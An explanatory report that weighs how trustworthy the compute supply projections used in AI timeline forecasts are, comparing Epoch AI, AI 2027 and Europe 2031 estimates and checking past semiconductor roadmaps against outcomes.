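# How trustworthy are the compute supply projections behind AI timeline forecasts?

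## What is a compute supply projection, and where does it enter an AI forecast?

A compute supply projection estimates how much computing power ("compute") will be available to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models at some future date. These projections matter for forecasting when AI will gain new abilities, because developers have so far improved their models in large part by using more compute.

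*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls forecasts based on trends in processing power, hardware investment and training compute "compute-centric models". These models' central dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, are now in the 2030s. The most recent large expert survey in the review has a median date of 2047 for a similar milestone. The review counts compute trends among the inputs with real predictive signal, because they follow from hardware economics and from investors' bets with their own money. Compute is also the part of an AI forecast that outsiders can most easily check against what companies build.

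### FLOP, FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The compute used in a training run is given as total FLOP, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The total FLOP a chip performs is its top speed multiplied by the number of seconds it runs and by the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice.

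Because these rates are so large, analysts often count in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. The H100 is a chip from Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer. To convert another chip to H100e, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, divides that chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in AI, by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 works out to about 2.3 H100e.

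Chip counts alone can be a misleading measure of compute supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled. Those roughly 800,000 chips provided 2 million H100e of computing power.

The H100e is based on a chip's specified computing performance, but memory and the links between chips also affect how much useful work a system does, especially when it runs models rather than training them. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A projection in H100e could therefore correctly predict the supply of chips and still greatly underestimate how much AI work they can do.

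### Four quantities that people confuse

New capacity is what chip companies ship in a quarter or a year. Nobody publishes a full count, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers volumes from revenue, prices and company statements. Even for past shipments, most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023.

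The compute stock is all the capacity in existence. Based on chips sold, it was around 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so the operating stock is smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at about 16 million if the delay is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. By Epoch AI's count, the compute stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

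One developer's share is harder to estimate, because the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from such companies. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, could use perhaps 1.6 million, because Google rents much of the rest to customers or needs it for other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That was 10% to 15% of the operating stock.

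The largest training run is a total in FLOP, which makes it a different kind of quantity from the other three. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. This number is only loosely related to the size of a developer's fleet. At full theoretical speed, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e could perform 5×10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours, or in five days at a third of that speed. But no developer uses its whole fleet for one run, so the fleet can keep growing while the largest run does not. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and development, and in 2024 most of the research half went to experiments rather than to final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that the big companies throw "a lot of total compute at experiments"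 to find out which training recipes work.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources give growth per year and others give doubling times. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. For new capacity, *g* is 2.5, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about nine months. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/*d*).

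| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth if it lasted five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 98× |
| Compute stock, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 390× |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1× | 6 months | 1,200× |
| Largest training runs, since 2018 | 4.2× | 6 months | 1,300× |

The differences between the rates look small in the second column and very large in the last, so a forecaster's choice of rate matters a good deal. The rates also cannot all persist. The stock is the sum of past shipments, and its growth rate still reflects the surge of 2023. If shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5-fold. A developer's compute can grow faster than the stock only until the developer holds most of the stock.

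The compute used in the largest runs also grew because the runs got longer. Epoch AI breaks the trend into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold). Longer training needs no additional chips, but developers cannot extend runs indefinitely. Epoch AI warns that if runs stop getting longer, growth in their compute could slow after 2027 unless developers use more chips for each run.

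### Two ways to project supply

The simpler method is to extend a past growth rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, does this with two hardware rates: compute per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Multiplied together, these give 3.75-fold growth in compute a year, which the report connects to the roughly 4-fold annual growth of the largest training runs. The match is partly coincidental, because the runs also grew through longer training, which neither rate measures.

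Extending a trend requires few inputs and carries forward whatever drove it, including causes nobody has identified. But the method includes nothing that would make the projected trend stop.

The alternative is to build the total from components. On the demand side, this means multiplying spending by price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. A 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI started from a largest training run costing $61 million and about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives some 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Spending and price-performance then both grow. To stop spending from overtaking the world economy, the model replaces raw spending *v* with *l*(1 − e^(−*v*/*l*)), where *l* is a ceiling. The formula leaves *v* almost unchanged while it is small and levels off at *l* as *v* grows. The model's 80% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product, or about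 $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for one run at 2023 output. The choice of ceiling hardly affects projected compute in the early years, but later the hundredfold uncertainty about it passes almost directly into the projection.

On the supply side, the inputs are physical. Factories print processor dies on silicon wafers, advanced packaging joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the finished chips need electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice what its chips do, so one gigawatt (GW) can host about 700,000 H100s. The analyst works out how many chips each input would allow and takes the smallest number. In an invented example, if next year's wafers suffice for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million, memory for 7 million and power for 9 million, the projection is 7 million, and a 20% error in the wafer figure would not change it. Epoch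 AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the reverse calculation, from chips sold to the wafers, packaging and memory they must have used, which gives a check on the sales estimates.

The physical method has its own sources of error. An analyst will project too much compute if they overlook a limit, and probably too little if they treat today's tightest limit as fixed, because shortages make suppliers expand.

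### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and log error

A forecast is what someone expects to happen. A scenario is what would follow from stated assumptions, whether or not anyone expects them to hold. A target is what someone is aiming for. All three appear as lines on the same sort of chart, and Epoch AI's article on frontier laboratories has an example of each. Outside analysts forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW of data centre capacity by the end of 2026. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon has a target of 1 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips online in 2026. In the article's scenario, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, reaching about 80% within five years.

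Forecasts, targets and scenarios can overlap. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" GW in 2027 is at least partly a target, because OpenAI itself must arrange and pay for that capacity. The distinction matters when judging a track record. A wrong forecast counts against the forecaster's judgement, but a missed target may only mean that somebody aimed high, and a scenario whose assumptions failed has not been tested. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat even AGI forecasts somewhat as scenarios, using them to structure preparation rather than as single dates to optimise around.

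Percentage errors are a poor way to score forecasts of quantities that grow this fast. If a forecaster expects 10 million H100e and 20 million arrive, the outcome is 100% above the forecast. If 5 million arrive, it is 50% below, although the forecast was off by a factor of two both times. The log error, which is the logarithm of the actual value divided by the forecast value, is the same size in both cases. In base 10, it is +0.30 in the first case and −0.30 in the second, where a positive value means the forecast was too low. Log errors are also easy to convert into time. For a quantity that doubles every nine months, a log error of 0.30 equals nine months of growth.

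### From compute to a date

Timeline models must also account for software efficiency, because each year developers find better algorithms and data that let them reach the same performance with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some reference date. If training compute grows 4-fold in a year and software efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold.

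The forecaster then sets the effective compute required for the milestone and finds the year when the projection reaches it. If the requirement is 1,000 times today's level and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone is three years away. Epoch AI's 2023 model repeats this calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The share of runs that reach the requirement by a given year is the model's probability that the milestone arrives by then. Its median for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, was 2029, and its 90th percentile was 2084.

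Software is much the less certain of the two factors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, while Genewein and colleagues use 3-fold. The two factors are also not fully separate. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶. If software gains commonly grow with scale like this, some apparent software progress comes from scaling up, and a shortfall in compute would slow both factors. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

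The approach is older than the present boom. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain in operations per second and predicted AGI for 2010; in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the approach developed from there. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much compute it would take to *train* something like a human brain, and used effective compute to account for software progress. Its median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

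Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses the same kind of compute requirement as Cotra's but lets AI speed up its own development. It divides research into many tasks. AI takes over more of these tasks as effective compute rises, and the extra research effort raises software efficiency further. With Davidson's settings, the model gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms have since advanced faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

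*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI that gives 2034 with its median settings, determines compute supply partly within the simulation instead of fixing it all beforehand. Investment in compute responds to what AI earns in the model, and expanding too quickly adds costs.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the timelines model behind the group's AI 2027 scenario, does not use the brain to set the required level. It originally set that level by extrapolating the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two alternatives: how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. In the same update, the group concedes that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability looks "increasingly fraught".

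These models need different projections. Epoch AI's 2023 model needs the size of the largest training run. GATE models compute across the whole economy and splits it between training and use. The AI Futures Model needs the leading developer's compute, which is also used for the experiments that drive software progress. In most of its simulations, software accounts for most of the advance to AGI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches fairly similar conclusions with far fewer parts. It identifies the main uncertainties as how to measure algorithmic progress and the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real tasks.

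## How are today's projections built, and whose numbers do they borrow?

Later forecasters have drawn on two projections that build a compute total from components. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) accompanies AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI systems overtake human AI researchers during 2027. The forecast starts from the world's compute stock and works down to one company's training runs. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run developers could carry out by 2030 if they were willing to pay for it. Epoch AI's projection is closer to a scenario than to a forecast like Dean's, because it leaves open whether anyone will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

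### The AI 2027 forecast of the compute stock

Dean multiplies an annual growth factor of 1.35 for chip efficiency (computing performance per unit of chip area) by one of 1.65 for chip production (measured in area). The product is 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. At that rate, 10 million H100e in March 2025 become about 93 million by December 2027, and the forecast's yearly figures reach 100 million.

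| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chips produced, in H100-sized units (millions) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New compute (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Compute stock at year end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power for AI data centres (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

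Each year's new compute is the first row times the second. The stock is roughly the running total, minus chips more than about four years old. The two growth rates describe new capacity, and the stock's growth follows with a delay. The 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 is close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later counted.

The efficiency rate comes from a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Dean expected Rubin, Nvidia's chip generation for 2027, to reach 6×10¹⁵ with about 2.4 times the die area. Performance per unit of area would then rise 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.36-fold a year. This is only a partial check, because Dean estimated Rubin's speed partly from rumours.

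Dean set the 2027 efficiency figure at 2.4, above the 2.2 that the trend alone would give, because AI 2027 assumes that AI companies will be automating some chip design by then. This assumption slightly raises the scenario's projected compute supply, by about 5 million H100e.

### Raising the suppliers' plans, then cutting them

Chip production needs wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Dean expected packaging and memory to limit production most. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, had announced plans to expand packaging about 1.6-fold a year through 2026. SK Hynix, the largest supplier of HBM, projected that demand would grow 1.6-fold a year.

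Dean thought both companies would beat these figures because each had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024, so the forecast raises the rate to 2. It then divides the rate by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Memory makers were moving from stacks of 8 chips to stacks of 12 and 16, and packaging was becoming more complex. The result is 1.67, rounded to 1.65.

The two adjustments nearly cancel, so the result is close to what the suppliers had announced. Without the cut for difficulty, compute would grow 2.7-fold a year, and the 10 million H100e of March 2025 would become about 150 million by December 2027. With only the cut, compute would grow 1.8-fold a year and reach about 50 million. Dean gives reasons for both adjustments but no calculation for the figures 2 and 1.2.

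The raise, at least, looks sound for packaging. Epoch AI's documentation of chip components puts TSMC's capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, about 1.9 times as much. Even these figures are second-hand. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so they come from the trade publication SemiWiki and the market researcher TrendForce.

The memory figure has a different weakness. Epoch AI had cited the same SK Hynix projection in 2024 and thought it probably referred to revenue. Revenue can rise with prices even if no more memory is produced. An analyst firm that Epoch AI also cited expected HBM volume to grow only 45% a year.

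### Why wafers were supposed to bind only after 2027

Dean estimated the wafer capacity of TSMC's two most advanced processes, N5 and N3, by dividing their revenue by the price of a wafer. The result was 2.5 million wafers in 2023. Each wafer yields about 28 working chips the size of an H100, so that capacity was enough for 70 million such chips. AI chips accounted for about 2 million, or 3%. The 25 million projected for 2027 would fill only 36% of the 2023 capacity.

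After 2027 the slack runs out, and AI chip production can grow little faster than the factories themselves, which were expanding about 15% a year. Dean expects growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold a year to around 1.25-fold. If efficiency still improved 1.35-fold a year, new compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold. A timeline model that extends the earlier rate into the 2030s leaves out this slowdown.

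The shortage had already begun by 2026, when SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, named N3 wafers among the biggest constraints on AI chips in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. By July, AI had grown from a marginal user of TSMC's factories into a main source of its revenue, Morgan (2026) reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*.

One likely reason for the miss is that Dean pooled TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity. Making 25 million H100-sized chips a year takes about 74,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC was producing about 130,000 N5 wafers and 50,000 N3 wafers a month at the end of 2023. The combined 180,000 was more than enough, but N3 output alone fell short, and Dean expected Rubin to use N3. Apple had also taken about 90% of N3 output in 2023.

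### From the world's stock to one company's training run

The forecast next estimates how much of the stock the leading AI company can use, with OpenAI as the example. From OpenAI's reported computing costs, Dean infers that it rented about 250,000 H100s on average during 2024 and 460,000 by the end of the year. That was about 5% of the stock. The forecast projects that the leading company's share will reach 20% by the end of 2027.

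If the company's share of the compute stock grows 1.5-fold a year and the stock grows 2.25-fold, the company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year. Over three years that is about 39-fold, which would take it from 460,000 H100e to 18 million. Elsewhere in the same document, the share grows 1.4-fold a year, which would give about 14 million.

For 2025, Dean worked from announced budgets. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI. It had put 55% of its spending into AI servers the year before, and Dean assumed 70% for 2025, or $56 billion. At about $23,000 per H100e, that buys 2.4 million H100e. Companies had not announced budgets for 2027, so Dean based the later shares on which companies seemed likely to earn most from AI. Meta's share of the chips falls from 12% to 9%, for example, because Dean expected its mostly open models to bring in less revenue. Dean notes relatively high uncertainty about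 the leading company's own data centres.

The 1.5-fold rate may be too high. In its 2026 article on frontier laboratories, Epoch AI puts the growth in OpenAI's share at about a third a year rather than a half. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain OpenAI's recent 4-fold growth.

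The last step is to calculate the compute used in a training run. For "Agent-2", a fictional model that trains from April 2026 to March 2027 in the scenario, Dean takes a stock of 38 million H100e, gives the leading company 14% of it, and assigns 36% of that company's compute to training. This leaves 1.9 million H100e, which perform 2×10²⁸ operations in a year at about a third of their top 16-bit speed.

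Dean has less confidence in each successive step. The document labels its sections on production and company shares "uncertain but informed", but calls the division of compute inside the company a best guess. The stock of 100 million H100e is the best-supported part of the forecast. A timeline model that uses the projected training runs depends on that figure and on every guess about shares and allocation.

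### Epoch AI's four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI started by extrapolating the compute used in the largest training runs, which had been growing about 4-fold a year. Six more years of that growth would lead from Meta's Llama 3.1, at about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, to 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, or 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI then estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow, with 80% intervals.

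| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Data and latency limit the size of a single training run but don't affect how many chips exist. The data estimate uses a rule of thumb that efficient training takes 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). Each parameter requires six operations per token. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which by this rule suits a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training that model would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion operations, or 7.5×10²⁸. Images and video would add to the supply of data. Epoch AI left out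 AI-generated data, which might raise the limit a great deal.

Latency is the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model's layers and between chips. A model learns from its data in batches, and each batch must finish before the next begins, so beyond some point adding chips cannot shorten the training run.

Taking the four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, so the trend could continue to 2030. It expected power to be the first limit reached, followed by chips.

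### From 40 GW of data centres to 8 GW for one run

Epoch AI estimates that a 2030 training run with 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 would need about 6 GW. Llama 3.1 used 16,000 H100s at about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 MW. By 2030, chips would be 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the energy again, and the run would last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times Llama's power rather than 5,000 times.

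To find out whether a developer could get that much electricity in the United States, Epoch AI went through five steps:

1. US data centres used a little over 20 GW on average. The International Energy Agency's figure for 2022 works out at about 23 GW. Estimates from the consultancy McKinsey and the bank Goldman Sachs come to about 17 GW, but use was growing fast.
2. Data centres do not run at full capacity all the time. Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, reported 60% average use, and experts suggested 40% to 50%. Total capacity was therefore between 33 and 50 GW, with 40 GW as the central figure.
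3. At 15% growth a year, 40 GW becomes about 90 GW by 2030.
4. Data centres for purposes other than AI had about 37 GW. At 8% growth they would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW that AI had at the end of 2023.
5. The developer with the most compute might hold 33% of AI capacity and devote 80% of that to one run. This gives 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

Most of the borrowed numbers enter in the third step. Dominion's plans implied growth of 10% to 15% a year, and NOVEC, a smaller Virginia utility, expected 17%. Goldman Sachs projected 15%, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, considered the same rate in a scenario where AI use expands rapidly. SemiAnalysis tracked growth of about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023 and counted plans for 32% a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI judged anything from 10% to 30% a year achievable.

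These sources mostly forecast how much electricity data centres would use, while Epoch AI needed to know how much they could get. It acknowledged that this made its estimate arguably conservative. It also assumed that nobody would expand the power supply beyond what utilities and analysts already expected, even though it calculated that power plants would be affordable compared with the chips.

Because the fourth step subtracts one large number from another, small errors in the assumed growth rates become large errors in the power left for AI. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 11 GW. At 20%, it would get about 60 GW. Goldman Sachs expected non-AI use to grow by almost 11% a year, and using that rate instead of 8% would leave about 22 GW for AI.

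Dean's AI 2027 forecast, written eight months after Epoch AI's analysis, projects that AI will use about 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027, far above the 30 GW that Epoch AI derived for 2030. The figures differ mainly because Epoch AI treated power as a limit on the number of chips. Dean instead projects the number of chips first, then calculates their electricity use and notes that it would be only about 3.5% of US generating capacity.

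The two also disagree about the fifth step. Epoch AI derived its 80% by assuming that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, while this year's training takes four times as much. Dean puts all of OpenAI's training at 40% of its compute in 2024. If nothing else changes, using 40% in Epoch AI's calculation would halve the 8 GW to 4 GW, below the 6 GW the run needs.

### Chips, and what the wide ranges represent

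For chips, Epoch AI relied on suppliers' figures. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, which Epoch AI translated into about 35% annual growth in the number of chips after allowing for higher prices. The chip designer AMD expected 70% growth in its market, or about 60% in volume. Packaging capacity had recently grown by between 30% and 100% a year. Epoch AI used that range for chip production and assumed that each chip's performance would improve 44% a year.

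In the median case, about 100 million H100e would be available for a single training run in 2030, after subtracting what rival developers use and what is needed to serve users. AI 2027 forecasts the same number for 2027, but as the total world stock.

The ranges come from a simulation. For each input, Epoch AI's researchers guessed a low, a middle and a high value (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), fitted a curve through them and drew many random combinations of values. They linked some inputs, so a draw with fast growth in chip production tended to have fast growth in power too. If the inputs varied independently, one of them would more often be low and hold back the rest.

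The largest runs within the 80% interval for power are 100 times the size of the smallest, a gap equal to more than three years of growth at 4-fold a year. Giving this range shows uncertainty that a single line on a chart would hide. But its width reflects how unsure the researchers felt about each input, and they did not compare it with the size of past forecasting errors.

### What changed in 2026

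Newer projections place the long-term limit further up the supply chain, at extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, growth in the world's AI compute slows from 3.4-fold a year in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The forecast has the total power draw of this compute rising from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031.

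The machines serve mainly as a check on that number. According to an earlier draft of Europe 2031, it came from a then unpublished AI Futures Project projection of 300 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 extended that projection by a year with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, to get 373 GW for 2031. The 300 GW projection replaced a figure of 435 GW for 2030, which Europe 2031 traces to the spreadsheet behind the AI 2027 forecast.

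For the check, Europe 2031 builds on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If all their capacity went to AI, they could make 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. Half their capacity would make 390 to 430 GW, so 373 GW fits. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of half. In findings published by EnergyNow (2026), the energy-data company Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. At 30%, the same machines would make only about 235 to 260 GW.

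Enverus has a much lower projection, even though it identifies the same machine as scarce. It expects yearly output of AI chips to rise from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. If output grew by the same percentage each year, factories would make about 63 GW of chips from 2026 to 2030. Doubling that to allow for cooling and other equipment gives about 125 GW, less than half of the 270 GW needed over the same years to reach the AI Futures Project's 300 GW.

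A more useful change may be to measure the limits instead of guessing which one constrains production. Epoch AI now compares the components that AI chips used in each quarter with the world's supply of them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* shows that packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, and that the constraint then shifted.

### Where the inputs come from

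The AI 2027 forecast and the 2030 study use different methods but some of the same data. Both use TSMC's plan for packaging, SK Hynix's projection for memory, and the analyst firm Omdia's estimates of how many chips each company bought. Dean also checks company totals against ranges from the Epoch AI study. Agreement between the two about chips would be weak evidence that either is right, because an error in TSMC's or Omdia's figures would affect both.

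Borrowed numbers can also go out of date quickly. In 2026, Omdia raised its forecast of that year's growth in semiconductor revenue from 62.7% to 94.1% within three months, Carter reported for the technology news site Digit. Supplier guidance can also change. TSMC's packaging plan, for example, is partly a target that the company can change when orders change.

The table sorts the main inputs by origin. The rates of technical improvement come from measured trends, while estimates of how much of the world's compute stock goes to one developer, and how much of that goes to one training run, depend mostly on judgement.

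| Projection | Input | Kind of origin | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Chip efficiency, 1.35× a year | Measured trend | Epoch AI's historical data |
| Dean | Packaging and memory, 1.6× a year | Supplier guidance | TSMC and SK Hynix |
| Dean | Raise to 2×, then divide by 1.2 | Author's judgement | Expansion in 2024; harder manufacturing |
| Dean | Chip production slows to 1.25× after 2027 | Author's judgement | Wafer capacity inferred from TSMC's revenue |
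| Dean | Leading company's share, 5% to 20% | Author's judgement | Reported costs, announced budgets, expected AI revenue |
| Dean | 36% to 40% of compute for training, to early 2027 | Author's judgement | Estimate of OpenAI's use in 2024 |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, 4× a year | Measured trend | Its own data on AI models |
| Epoch AI | Energy efficiency, 1.28× a year | Measured trend | Its own data on chips |
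| Epoch AI | US data centre capacity, 40 GW | Agency, bank and analyst estimates | International Energy Agency, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs, Dominion, SemiAnalysis |
| Epoch AI | Total capacity growth, 15% a year | Utility, bank and analyst forecasts | Dominion, NOVEC, Goldman Sachs, EPRI, SemiAnalysis |
| Epoch AI | Non-AI growth, 8% a year | Analyst forecast | SemiAnalysis; Goldman Sachs was higher |
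| Epoch AI | Chip production growth, 30% to 100% a year | Supplier guidance and recent growth | TSMC, AMD, SK Hynix |
| Epoch AI | Largest developer's share, 33% | Author's judgement | Chip counts from Omdia and other analysts |
| Epoch AI | 80% of that share for one run | Author's judgement | Simple argument about training and serving |
| Europe 2031 | 373 GW in 2031 | Another group's forecast | AI Futures Project, extended by one year |
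| Europe 2031 | EUV ceiling, 780 to 870 GW | Analyst estimate | Dylan Patel |
| Europe 2031 | Half of EUV capacity for AI | Author's judgement | Enverus expects about 30% |

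## How accurate were the semiconductor industry's own roadmaps?

Both the AI 2027 forecast and Epoch AI's study of 2030 rely on what chip companies expect to be able to make. From 1992 the semiconductor industry published such expectations as roadmaps, shared lists of the technical levels it needed or intended to reach and by when. Each edition looked about 15 years ahead, so the early ones can now be checked against what happened. The industry shrank the features on its chips faster than the roadmaps of the 1990s anticipated. But the 2001 edition's figure for clock speed in 2016, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, was about seven times too high.

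### Who wrote the roadmaps, and how

Sematech, a research consortium of US chip makers, held the first planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 a federal advisory committee gathered nearly 100 specialists to ask whether the country could make a memory chip with features of 0.12 microns (120 nanometres, or nm) by 2000, about one generation earlier than expected. Spencer and Seidel (2004) recall in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the industry thought it could speed up the technology but questioned whether doing so made economic sense.

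The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, then took over. In November 1992, Intel chairman Gordon Moore led a three-day workshop in Texas, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government worked in 11 groups to agree on the first 15-year roadmap. Almost 300 people attended the meeting for the 1994 edition. The association published the third US edition, the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, in 1997.

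Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the roadmap effort in 1998, and the next full edition, in 1999, was called the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). For the 2001 edition, 839 experts volunteered their time. A little over half worked for chip makers and about a fifth for suppliers of equipment and materials.

The work began with a summary table, in which a coordinating committee projected the feature size, chip area, clock speed, voltage and wafer diameter for each future year, largely by extending past trends. Working groups on lithography (printing patterns on the wafer), wiring, packaging and other fields then worked out what their own field would have to achieve to match, and the committee revised the table where their answers clashed. The 2001 ITRS describes the table as a "top-down business incentive" that balances the working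 groups' tendency to become conservative.

Continuing the trend was also the easiest thing to agree on. The 1994 edition assumed another 15 years of Moore's law, which its editors took to mean a fourfold increase in chip complexity every three years. Many experts objected that this pace would be extremely hard to keep up. But Spencer and Seidel write that "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the committee kept the fourfold rate in its plan.

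### Feature sizes: too slow

Chip companies name their processes in nanometres, but names such as N3 no longer match any dimension on the chip. The roadmaps from the late 1990s used the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest wiring of a memory chip (DRAM). A generation counted as reached when a factory shipped 10,000 chips a month, and from 2000 a second company also had to start production within three months.

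How accurate a roadmap looks can depend on the measure used. The 2001 ITRS projected that processors would reach a half-pitch of 22 nm in 2016. The tightest wiring in Intel's "14 nm" process of 2014 had a half-pitch of 26 nm, so Intel was slightly behind the roadmap in 2016. Judged by the process name alone, it would have beaten the target two years early.

The next table gives the year in which each edition placed each generation. The 1999 edition's dates come from the 2000 update of the ITRS, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, which reprints them.

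| Feature size | 1992 edition | 1994 edition | 1997 edition | 1999 edition | Reached, or expected in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1998 | 1997 | n/a | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 (as 120 nm) | 2004 | 2003 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2007 | 2006 | 2005 | 2003 (expected) |
| 70 nm | n/a | 2010 | 2009 | 2008 | 2006 (expected) |

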